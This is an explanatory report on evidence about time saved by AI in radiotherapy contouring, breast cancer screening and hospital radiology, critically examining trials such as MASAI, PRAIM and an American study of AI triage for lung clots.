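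In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues (2025) timed 11 dosimetrists (staff who specialise in planning radiation doses) in Norway. Each outlined 12 head and neck organs for 20 patients. The median time was 55 minutes by hand and 17 minutes with software, a saving of 69%. Processing and importing the software's outlines took another 10 minutes, which reduces the saving to 51%. Those 10 minutes delay the treatment plan, but staff can do other work while the software runs. Manual times ranged from 17 to 151 minutes, so the saving depends on the patient and on who would otherwise have drawn the outlines.

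The fourth study covers OSAIRIS, an open-source tool for outlining the head and neck and the male pelvis, which a hospital-based team developed into a medical device. Constantinou, Hoole and Wong (2025) report in *OSAIRIS* that it saved 30.3 minutes (67%) per head and neck patient and 5.4 minutes (36%) per prostate patient, which implies manual times of about 45 and 15 minutes. The University of Cambridge describes the tool as around 2.5 times faster than a human, but these results imply about 3 times for head and neck patients and 1.6 times for prostate patients.

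| Study | Organs at risk | By hand (min) | With software (min) | Saved (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-centre trial | 11 in the chest | 55.0 | 10.0 | 45.0 (82%) |
| Søbstad and colleagues | 12 in the head and neck | 55 | 17 | 38 (69%) |
| Constantinou and colleagues | Head and neck | about 45 | about 15 | 30.3 (67%) |
| Delopoulos and colleagues | 9 in the chest | 25.1 | 12.5 | 12.6 (50%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Head and neck | 35.3 | 24.7 | 10.6 (30%) |
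| Constantinou and colleagues | Male pelvis | about 15 | about 10 | 5.4 (36%) |

The software saved time for dosimetrists in Norway and for physicians in Munich. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, a systematic review, describes a study by Lucido and colleagues in which an oncologist revised organ outlines drawn either by dosimetry assistants or by the software. In a department where assistants normally draw the first outlines, the software would mainly save the assistants' time, because the oncologist revises a draft either way.

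### The same 10.6 minutes as 30% or 49%

The lowest percentage in the table comes from the Taiwanese test of a GE Healthcare prototype. Chen and colleagues took an average of 35.3 minutes to outline all the organs at risk by hand. They spent 21.8 of those minutes on organs that the prototype could outline, such as the eyes, brainstem and salivary glands, and the other 13.5 on organs that it could not, including the spinal cord, larynx and oral cavity.

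With the prototype, oncologists spent 11.2 minutes on the organs it covered, down from 21.8, and still spent 13.5 minutes on the others. This saved 10.6 minutes, which reduced the time for the covered organs by 48.6% and the total time for outlining organs by 30.0%, from 35.3 minutes. For most head and neck patients, oncologists can skip the structures above the base of the skull, many of which the prototype covered. The saving then drops to 5.1 minutes out of 25.7, or 20%.

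None of these totals includes the target volume. Suppose that outlining it takes an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Work included | By hand (min) | With software (min) | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs the software covers | 21.8 | 11.2 | 48.6% |
| All organs at risk | 35.3 | 24.7 | 30.0% |
| All organs at risk, plus an hour on the target | 95.3 | 84.7 | 11.1% |

A hospital comparing products should therefore ask for the minutes saved per patient and a list of the organs included. Newer versions of this prototype also outline the spinal cord, oesophagus and oral cavity, so they might save more time even if they outline the original organs no better.

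### What the reviewer still has to do

The man with lung cancer still needs an oncologist to outline his target volume. The oncologist or a dosimetrist must then check and correct the software's organ outlines.

Some corrections are quick. Hope, Mundis and Sonke, arguing against the software in *Three discipline collaborative radiation therapy (3DCRT) special debate*, complain that its outlines routinely start and stop at the wrong level of the body, which gives clinicians steady extra work. But *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning-based auto-segmentation software* (2026) classes missing slices at the end of an organ as easy to fix, along with outlines that are slightly too small all round. Ragged borders are much harder to fix. Reviewers in that study accepted some oesophagus outlines with poor overlap scores but rejected the outline of a partly collapsed lung that had scored well.

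Researchers have looked for a score that predicts editing time, with mixed results. Constantinou and colleagues found that the Hausdorff distance predicted it better than the Dice score, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Delopoulos and colleagues found clear correlations for only a few organs and concluded that they could not use geometric scores to estimate the time saved.

The reviewer also decides which errors to leave uncorrected. Chen and colleagues told their oncologists to consider how far an organ lay from the high-dose region and how serious the complications of irradiating it would be. Leaving some errors uncorrected saves time, but the judgement is difficult because the reviewer usually edits the outlines before anyone has calculated the dose, and an error that looks harmless may turn out to lie in the path of a beam. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring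 in radiotherapy* (2024) makes the professional who approves the outlines ultimately responsible for their clinical use, whether or not that person changed them.

### Less editing over 18 months

Timing studies usually cover only a few dozen patients, and the staff know they are being timed. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) instead followed routine work for 18 months at a large London department, where about 40 people used MVision's software. For 1,255 patients, a script compared each organ outline from the software with the one that staff finally approved.

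Staff changed the outlines less over time. The average surface Dice between the software's outline and the approved one rose from 0.87 to 0.97 at a tolerance of 3 mm. The share of outlines that staff approved unchanged rose from 21.5% to 40%.

One explanation is that the software's outlines and the department's standards became more alike. The department changed its convention for outlining the top of the thigh bone to match the software's, and it set the software to enlarge the spinal cord outline by 1 mm. The manufacturer also improved the heart outline after the department complained. But these changes explain only part of the trend. When Mason and colleagues left out these three structures, the share of unedited outlines still rose from 24.5% to at least 40%. The average surface Dice for the remaining organs hardly changed, which suggests that most of the edits staff stopped making had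 been small.

Staff said they had stopped correcting places where an error could not affect the treatment plan. If so, the department was simply saving time. Automation bias may instead have led staff to accept outlines they would once have corrected. Mason and colleagues could not distinguish between the two explanations and thought both probably played a part.

The audit contains some evidence that staff were still paying attention. They corrected outlines for a patient with transplanted kidneys and for several patients in whom the software had outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus. However, the script measured only how much staff had edited, so an outline with a mistake that nobody corrected would receive a perfect score.

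Three further checks could separate the explanations. Running the old and new software versions on the same scans would show whether the model had improved. Experts who had not seen the software's outlines could outline a sample of organs from early and late in the audit. If the approved outlines had moved away from the experts' and towards the software's between the two periods, staff would be accepting errors. Calculating the dose would show whether those errors mattered.

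In *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring*, Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues (2023) tried the second and third checks when their own department introduced software for outlining pelvic organs. Three expert planners outlined 10 patients from before the change and 10 from after it, without knowing which were which. The average Dice between the experts' outlines and those used for treatment rose slightly for the bladder and thigh bones. It fell from 0.88 to 0.85 for the rectum, but not significantly. Maximum doses to the bladder and rectum did not change significantly either. They concluded that automation bias was present but did little harm, though 20 patients are too few to rule out occasional serious errors.

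Averages can also hide differences between individuals. In *Detecting automation bias in AI autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues tracked four radiographers at a cancer centre in Cyprus who edited outlines for more than 400 patients. For 13 of 14 structures, they edited less than staff had during the initial testing of the software. The researchers showed them these results in July 2024, and within ten days one radiographer's average surface Dice fell from 0.95 to 0.66, which means they were editing far more. A sudden change in the software is unlikely to explain this. But the extra editing may not have improved the outlines, because someone who has just seen a chart of their own habits may make unnecessary corrections. The pilot tested a commercial monitoring product, and two of the paper's authors worked for a company called Inpictura.

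### Does the first outline influence the final one?

*Anchoring* is an editor's tendency to stay too close to the starting outline, so that the final outline depends on the starting point as well as the anatomy. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) tested for anchoring in outlines for patients with bladder cancer. The bladder changes shape from day to day, so some treatment machines adapt the target volume at each session, and a physician then reviews the result.

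Thirteen physicians edited outlines of the target on ten scans. They saw each scan three times over up to three months, each time with a starting outline from a different algorithm. They did not know which algorithm had produced each outline. The researchers chose 13 sections of the border where the outlines from two of the algorithms differed by more than 5 mm. They used nearby landmarks such as bone to establish the correct position of each section.

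With 13 physicians and 13 sections, there were 169 comparisons between the two starting points. In 151 of them (89%), the outline that started further from the correct position also ended further from it. On average,

remaining error ≈ 0.70 × starting error,

so a border that started 10 mm out of place was still about 7 mm out after correction. The factor ranged from 0.43 for the physician who corrected most to about 1 for one who, on average, removed none of the error. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience did slightly better. Combining all 13 physicians' outlines into a consensus didn't remove the problem, because they had all started from the same error. The consensus still kept about 62% of it.

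The study took place at a single hospital, and the researchers deliberately picked sections with large disagreements. Scans also don't show exactly where a target volume ends, so anchoring may be weaker for organs with clear borders. In *Generalizability, robustness, and correction bias of segmentations of thoracic organs at risk* (2025), experts corrected outlines of four chest organs from two models. The corrections stayed significantly biased towards the model's original outline, but the average Dice between the two corrected versions was 0.93, ranging from 0.88 for the trachea to 0.98 for the heart.

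Anchoring makes it harder to interpret studies that report better agreement between clinicians. In *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two experienced oncologists outlined the same 15 patients by hand and, two months later, by correcting software outlines. With the software, the Dice score between their target volumes rose from 0.78 to 0.89. But their corrected outlines of the target and the rectum were generally no closer to a three-expert consensus than their manual ones. The oncologists probably agreed more because they had started from the same draft.

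Anchoring can also help, because staying close to the draft improves the result if the draft is better than what the clinician would have drawn. This may partly explain why accuracy rose in the five-centre trial. Anchoring is dangerous when the draft is wrong.

In an exercise called "Mystery Shopping", the OSAIRIS team planted errors in the software's outlines and checked whether clinicians removed them. Clinicians removed 81% of the errors in prostate cases and 72% in head and neck cases. Constantinou and colleagues found that the starting outline influenced clinicians more for some structures than for others.

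They also asked clinicians to rate outlines without telling them whether a colleague or the software had drawn each one. The clinicians did not rate their colleagues' best outlines above the software's. That supports using the tool for ordinary cases, where its drafts are good. The remaining errors are no less dangerous, though, since clinicians might also rate an outline highly if they missed an error in it.

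### When an outline error changes the dose

An outlining error matters most where the dose changes steeply. Suppose the dose falls by 3 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation dose) per millimetre at the edge of a tumour. If a nearby organ extends 2 mm closer to the tumour than its outline shows, its true maximum dose is about 6 Gy higher than the plan shows. On the far side of the organ, where the dose is low and nearly constant, the same error has almost no effect.

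Søbstad and colleagues compared the doses calculated for unedited automatic outlines, edited ones and manual ones. They planned each patient's treatment using carefully reviewed reference outlines, typically prescribing 66 to 68 Gy, and then calculated the dose that plan would deliver inside each of the other outlines. The average difference from the reference was below 3.2 Gy for every organ. For the maximum dose to the brainstem, it was 2.99 Gy with unedited outlines, 2.71 Gy after editing and 2.45 Gy with manual outlines.

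By this measure, the unedited outlines were on average nearly as good as the manual ones, and editing made little difference. But results varied widely between patients. The standard deviation for the unedited brainstem was 3.12 Gy, so some patients had differences of 6 Gy or more, which could determine whether a plan stays within a safety limit. The software also tended to draw the brainstem and spinal cord too wide, and the dosimetrists mostly left them that way.

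Another problem with this method is that the plans protected the organs as the reference outlines showed them. In a clinic, planners would work from the faulty outline and might direct a beam through the part of the organ that it leaves out. Arjmandi and colleagues came closer to clinical practice by making a new plan for each set of prostate outlines, and all of these plans met the hospital's criteria. This is only partly reassuring, because a plan can meet every criterion for an outline that is wrong. A stricter test would be to make the plan from the faulty outline and then calculate the dose to the correct one.

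Guberina and colleagues similarly calculated the dose to the strips of the bladder target that the outline had missed. A missed strip may still receive enough radiation because of the safety margin around the target. With a 3 mm margin, 38% of the strips received an effective dose below 95% before physicians corrected the algorithm's outline, and 23% did afterwards. With the corrected outlines, the figure fell to 15% at a 5 mm margin and 8% at 7 mm. There were only 13 test sections, so each percentage represents between one and five cases. The strips made up a median of 1.4% of the target. A wider margin compensates for errors that reviewers leave in the outline, but it also exposes more healthy tissue to radiation. One of the main reasons for adapting the plan at each session is to make that margin smaller.

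## How much reading does AI save in breast screening?

AI saves time in breast screening mainly by removing the need for one of the two standard readings. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that used AI risk scores to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the group with standard double reading. That is close to the 50% limit for this method, since at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram. The percentage of hours saved is probably smaller than the percentage of readings saved.

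### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) took place at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. They later excluded 19 women from the analysis.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored the examinations, and only those with the top score of 10 went to two radiologists. The radiologists also saw marks on suspicious places in the images. Because the trial introduced the scores and marks together, it cannot show how much each contributed to the results.

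*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the readings, recalls and detected cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers from two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
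|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, an increase of 29%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 9% to 51%. Some articles still quote a 20% increase from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the difference in that analysis was not statistically significant.

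Radiologists in the AI group recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so the number of women recalled who did not have cancer was almost the same, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other group.

### Why "12% fewer" interval cancers is a weak claim

Screening without the second reading could miss more cancers, many of which would appear as interval cancers, so the researchers made the interval cancer rate the trial's main outcome. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88.

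MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20%, so the researchers needed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.20 times that of double reading. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just below the 1.20 limit, so the AI-supported method passed.

The same confidence interval ranges from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The control group had 93 interval cancers, so for a group of the same size, that range corresponds to about 60 to 110. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear in about 41% of such trials.

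The announcements sounded more certain. The Lancet's press release, which ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, presented the 12% as a reduction caused by AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also led with fewer missed cancers, but it gave the counts of 82 and 93. The difference was 11 women, or about one for every 4,700 screened. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel more carefully described the 12% as nonsignificant.

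Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds in the AI group: 75 invasive cancers against 89, 38 larger or more advanced tumours against 48, and 43 cancers of more aggressive subtypes against 59. These results are encouraging, but the comparisons are descriptive and the categories overlap, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. A woman with a large, aggressive, invasive tumour counts in all three.

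The non-inferiority result still matters for workload because radiologists' readings fell by nearly half and the trial ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. A 20% increase would have meant about 19 more interval cancers in a group like this one, and whether that margin is strict enough is a clinical judgement.

### Why the saving stops at 50%

Suppose a programme screens *N* women. Double reading takes 2*N* readings. If software sends a share *d* of the examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one, the total falls to *N*(1 + *d*). The share of readings saved is

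(2*N* − *N*(1 + *d*)) / 2*N* = (1 − *d*) / 2.

Even if no examination goes to a second radiologist, the saving is only 50%, because someone still reads every examination once. The formula leaves out consensus meetings, in which radiologists discuss suspicious or disputed examinations.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in MASAI went to a single reader. With *d* = 0.10, the formula gives a saving of 45%, and the trial's counts give 44.2%.

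The small gap probably comes from consensus meetings and similar extra work. Two readings for each of the 52,872 women in the control group would make 105,744, but the researchers counted 3,948 more. In the AI group, they counted about 2,900 more than the formula gives. The extra work therefore fell by much less than half, which reduced the overall saving to slightly below 45%.

The saving also depends on where the threshold sits at each site. If different scanners or patients pushed 30% of examinations into the highest category, the saving would fall to 35%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an NHS study of Google's software, found that the threshold needed recalibrating when the study moved from old images to live ones at 12 sites.

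Single-reading programmes, such as those in the United States, have no second reading to drop. They can save reading time only if the software makes each reading faster or if some mammograms go unread.

### What happened when radiologists could choose

In Germany's PRAIM study, which kept double reading, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Vara's AI software tagged 57% of the examinations as normal in the worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change or keep the decision.

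Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts and changed their decision after 1,077 of them. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of those 1,077 cases. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would have been missed without the alerts, but the other reader might have caught some. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer, and they could see the "normal" tags before deciding. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because Vara's viewer initially had no synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images together. As a result, the AI group contained too many easy examinations, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis.

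The analysis gave more weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, taking into account which radiologists read them and whether the software tagged them as normal. This adjustment changed the results considerably.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
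| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjusted increase in detection had a confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. Eisemann and colleagues also ran the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of only 0.8%, which suggests that the method alone was not creating an effect. Still, a finding that depends this heavily on adjustment is weaker than one from a randomised trial. Vara, which had a commercial stake in the result, is listed among the authors' affiliations.

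Despite its size, the study doesn't show how much time the software saved, because the researchers could measure reading times only in the AI group. In that group, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert, and 99 seconds on those in the safety-net category. They would probably read an obviously normal mammogram quickly even without a tag.

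### Does AI make each reading faster?

Reader experiments can answer this question more directly because the same radiologists read with and without the software. Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and her colleagues ran an eye-tracking experiment of this kind in 2025. According to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, 12 radiologists read 150 examinations and distinguished women with cancer from those without it more accurately when they had AI support. There was no evidence of a difference in reading time, which averaged 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 seconds without it.

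One possible explanation comes from the eye-tracking data, which showed that radiologists spent more time on areas containing real lesions when they had AI support. Gommers thought that low AI scores helped them move quickly through clearly normal examinations, while high scores prompted a second look. The time saved on low-scoring examinations may therefore have been spent on high-scoring ones.

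Half the women in the experiment had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in screening. A real programme has many more normal examinations, so it might save some time overall, but the experiment cannot show whether it would. Another experiment, cited in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, also found no increase in reading time, with averages of 146 and 149 seconds. These are much longer than the times in the Dutch experiment, so reading times are comparable only within each study.

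In countries where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, the current case for AI therefore rests on finding more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a South Korean study, AI-STREAM, in which radiologists working alone found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. Recalls did not change significantly.

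### From fewer readings to fewer hours

Even with double reading, a 44% cut in readings does not mean a 44% cut in hours. MASAI removed second readings from the examinations with lower scores, which are probably the quickest to read, and kept them for the highest scores. If a lower-scoring examination takes *t*₁ seconds to read and a top-scoring one takes *t*₂, the share of time saved is

(1 − *d*)*t*₁ / 2[(1 − *d*)*t*₁ + *dt*₂].

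Suppose a radiologist takes 100 seconds to read each of the 10% of examinations with the top score and 40 seconds to read each of the others. Double reading of 1,000 examinations would take 25.6 hours. Reading only the top-scoring ones twice, as in MASAI, would take 15.6 hours. The number of readings falls by 45%, but reading time falls by 39%. If radiologists slow down from 40 to 50 seconds because they know nobody else will read the examination, the time saving drops to 29%.

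The NHS study of Google's software supports the same conclusion. Replacing the second reader entirely should halve the number of readings, not counting those needed to settle disagreements, but reading time fell by 32% in the researchers' simulation. Part of the gap is probably the time people still spend resolving disagreements between the software and the first reader.

MASAI's AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings. PRAIM's average reading times were 39 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds for the others. At those speeds, the Swedish sites would have saved roughly 525 to 900 hours over 20 months. If each of the 83 extra recalls took an hour of a radiologist's time, the saving would shrink by 83 hours, although the difference in recalls could be due to chance.

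### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

*Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She may have surgery, radiotherapy or drugs for it without benefit. Nobody can tell from a single case whether this has happened, so researchers have to compare groups over time.

In MASAI, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If AI had mainly found cancers that would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the drop in interval cancers should have been closer to 76. The other 65 could be cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening round, cancers that would never have caused harm, or a chance difference between the groups. All three probably contributed, but the trial doesn't yet show how much each did.

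The rise in sensitivity is not conclusive, because every extra cancer found at screening raises it, even a harmless one. Gommers and colleagues' sensitivity figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420, or 80.5%, for the AI group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, well above the control group's 73.8%.

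Hernström and colleagues reply that the extra cancers were clinically relevant. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were *in situ* cancers, which are still confined to the place where they began and may never spread. About half of these were high-grade, which makes them more likely to become invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. The high-grade *in situ* cancers are better evidence of benefit than the small invasive ones, because a programme would find small tumours that have not spread whether it was catching dangerous cancers early or harmless ones unnecessarily. The European expert panel, however, took the small invasive cancers as a sign of real benefit.

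PRAIM gives more reason for concern about overdiagnosis. After adjustment, AI was associated with one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, and in situ cancers accounted for about 0.6 of that increase. The detection rate for in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise for invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could have been due to chance. Among invasive cancers, detection of the lowest grade increased and detection of the highest grade fell. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the possibility of overdiagnosis but argue that some of the extra in situ cancers might otherwise have turned up later as invasive ones. They planned two to three years of follow-up to find out.

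Later screening rounds should help to show whether AI in MASAI mostly brought diagnoses forward or led to overdiagnosis. If it brought them forward, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group in those rounds. If the gap of 65 cancers persists, overdiagnosis becomes more likely. In *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, in The ASCO Post, trial leader Kristina Lång said that studies of future rounds and of cost-effectiveness would clarify the long-term benefits and risks.

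### Would it work outside southwest Sweden?

MASAI tested one AI program, Transpara, in one region of Sweden, which has an established screening programme. Other studies suggest that detection also increases with other programs and in other countries, but they used AI in different ways.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, a different program, Insight MMG, replaced one of the two readers. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist with AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. Danish radiologists found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI and 7.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 33.5%. If at least one person read every Danish examination, that reduction implies that about a third still had two readers. The Danish comparison was not randomised, so other changes in the programme may have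 contributed to these differences.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and calculated a 13% increase in detection, with a confidence interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. The reviewers advise against using this figure because the three studies addressed different questions. A programme considering single reading for most women should look at the trial that tested that arrangement.

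A Spanish trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 exceeded the 50% ceiling only because no one read the examinations that the software rated low-risk. According to OncoDaily's summary, *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the software automatically labelled these examinations as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The trial included 31,301 women, and about two-thirds of the examinations needed no radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

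The experience of the readers could matter as much as the software. In MASAI, a single radiologist decided most cases, and a less experienced radiologist might miss more or rely more on the AI score. Some programmes use double reading to support new readers, as the GEMINI centre does by pairing them with experienced colleagues. Single reading would remove that support unless the programme assigned work by experience. PRAIM offers some reassurance because it did not exclude radiologists by experience, but two readers still assessed each examination.

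Gommers says the trial does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still has to read each examination. Lång considers the evidence strong enough to start using AI-supported screening. She told Lund University that many Swedish regions have already done so and that getting started mostly means connecting the software to existing computer systems. The NHS experience with thresholds suggests that a new site should also check how many examinations the software sends to a second reader.

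Larger trials are under way. Norway's AIMS trial is intended to randomise 150,000 women, according to Veeva's listing, *Artificial intelligence in mammography screening in Norway*. In November 2026, the first UK centre began recruiting for EDITH, which should include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, describes three arms. One uses ordinary double reading, another uses AI after a human reading to look for missed cancers, and the third uses AI first to sort examinations by likelihood of cancer. Each centre will use one AI program chosen at random from several, so the results should depend less on a single manufacturer.

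NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* suggests that the trial could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists if it succeeds. The UK carries out about 2.1 million screenings a year, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*. A 45% saving would remove about 1.9 million readings. At the German speeds, that is 20,000 to 35,000 hours a year, or the work of 13 to 22 people at 1,600 hours each. Hundreds of specialists could each regain part of their week, but the total would fall far short of hundreds of full-time staff. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

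## Does AI save time in hospital radiology and colonoscopy?

There is little good evidence that AI saves time overall in hospital radiology. Studies that time individual readings often find a saving, but two hospital deployments of software for detecting blood clots in the lungs did not get results to patients sooner. In European breast screening, AI can remove the need for a second reading, but hospital scans are usually signed off by one radiologist, so there is no second reading to remove. In colonoscopy, AI helps doctors find more growths, which creates work.

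### Reading time, waiting time and caseload

Claims that AI saves time can refer to the minutes a radiologist spends on one scan, the hours a patient waits for the result, or the number of cases a radiologist finishes in a month. Improving one of these may not improve the others.

Suppose a scan waits 200 minutes in a queue and then takes 15 minutes to read. If the software shortens the reading by 27%, the radiologist saves about 4 minutes and the patient gets the result 2% sooner. If the software instead moves the scan to the front of the queue, the patient could get the result more than three hours sooner, but the radiologist saves no time and other patients wait slightly longer. A 27% cut in reading time would let a radiologist read 37% more scans per hour only if they spent all their working time reading scans.

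The 27% comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Mingyang Chen and colleagues, which also found a 12% relative improvement in sensitivity. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites it alongside a 2021 study by Schmuelling and colleagues, who examined an emergency department nine months after it introduced software for detecting lung clots. They found no reduction in the time taken to communicate reports or in the length of patients' stays. The two findings are compatible because the meta-analysis pooled reading times, while Schmuelling's team measured delays. The pooled figure also averages results from different tasks, and in the Dutch eye-tracking experiment on mammograms, AI did not shorten reading.

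Some of the largest reported savings are in waiting time. SimonMed (2026), an American imaging company, analysed more than 510,000 X-rays of bones and joints from before and after it introduced software that moves suspected fractures up the queue. The average wait for a report on a fracture fell by 83.8%, from about two days to under eight hours. But reports on X-rays without fractures also arrived sooner. Reordering a queue can't speed up every report, so something else must have changed between 2022 and 2025, such as staffing or the reporting system.

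Kettering General Hospital in England uses AI to flag chest X-rays that may show lung cancer. A radiographer there says a patient could have an X-ray and a CT scan completed and reported in one visit instead of days apart, according to NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early*. The shorter wait would matter to the patient even if staff saved no time, but the radiographer is describing what the software makes possible, not a measured result.

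### A study of 117,063 scans for lung clots

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated patients, so a faster diagnosis could save lives. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 CT scans for suspected clots at eight sites of an American academic health system between 2012 and 2024. In all, 389 radiologists signed the reports.

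The three largest sites introduced the AI software in August and September 2019, and the other five followed between July 2020 and July 2022. When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue, left the other scans in order, and displayed an orange alert with a heat map over the suspicious area.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 54,150 | 62,915 |
| Hours from order to diagnosis, all scans | 3.57 | 3.72 |
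| Hours when the radiologist diagnosed a clot | 3.23 | 3.61 |
| Hours when the radiologist found no clot | 3.61 | 3.72 |
| Scans from the emergency department | 56% | 75% |
| Scans repeated within 30 days | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| Scans per radiologist per month | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| Patients who died within 30 days | 4.3% | 5.1% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues emphasise that the time to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours while the number of scans rose by 16% and the monthly number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled. They suggest that AI may have made the workflow more productive, but these figures are only weak evidence for that.

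The paper sometimes calls the 3.6 hours "reading time", but it was measured from when a doctor ordered the scan, so most of it was probably waiting. With AI, the average rose by 9 minutes, with a standard error of about 4 minutes. For patients with a clot, whom the reordering should have helped most, it rose by 23 minutes. These patients got their diagnosis about 23 minutes sooner than patients without a clot before AI, but only 7 minutes sooner with it.

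Late alerts help to explain why reordering the queue did so little. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan. By then, the scan's place in the queue no longer mattered, and the software was checking a reading in progress.

The 16% increase is based on totals from periods of different lengths. The largest sites had more than seven years of data before AI and about five years with it, so the number of scans per month grew by much more than 16%. But that growth began long before the sites had the software. They did about 300 scans a month in 2013, 900 by 2020, and 1,200 to 1,600 from late 2020 to 2022.

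The number of scans per radiologist is also a poor measure of productivity. Ten of these scans a month are a small part of a radiologist's work, and the count could double if a department gave them to fewer people. The study had 309 signing radiologists in the period before AI and 187 in the period with it. According to the paper, changes in the workforce and long-term trends in scanning are possible explanations.

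The before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI, because the health system's share of emergency patients rose sharply and the COVID-19 pandemic began within months of the first installations. Deaths within 30 days rose by 0.8 percentage points, more than five times the standard error, although the paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged. Because the later patients may have been sicker, the comparison cannot establish that the software caused either the rise in deaths or the higher caseload.

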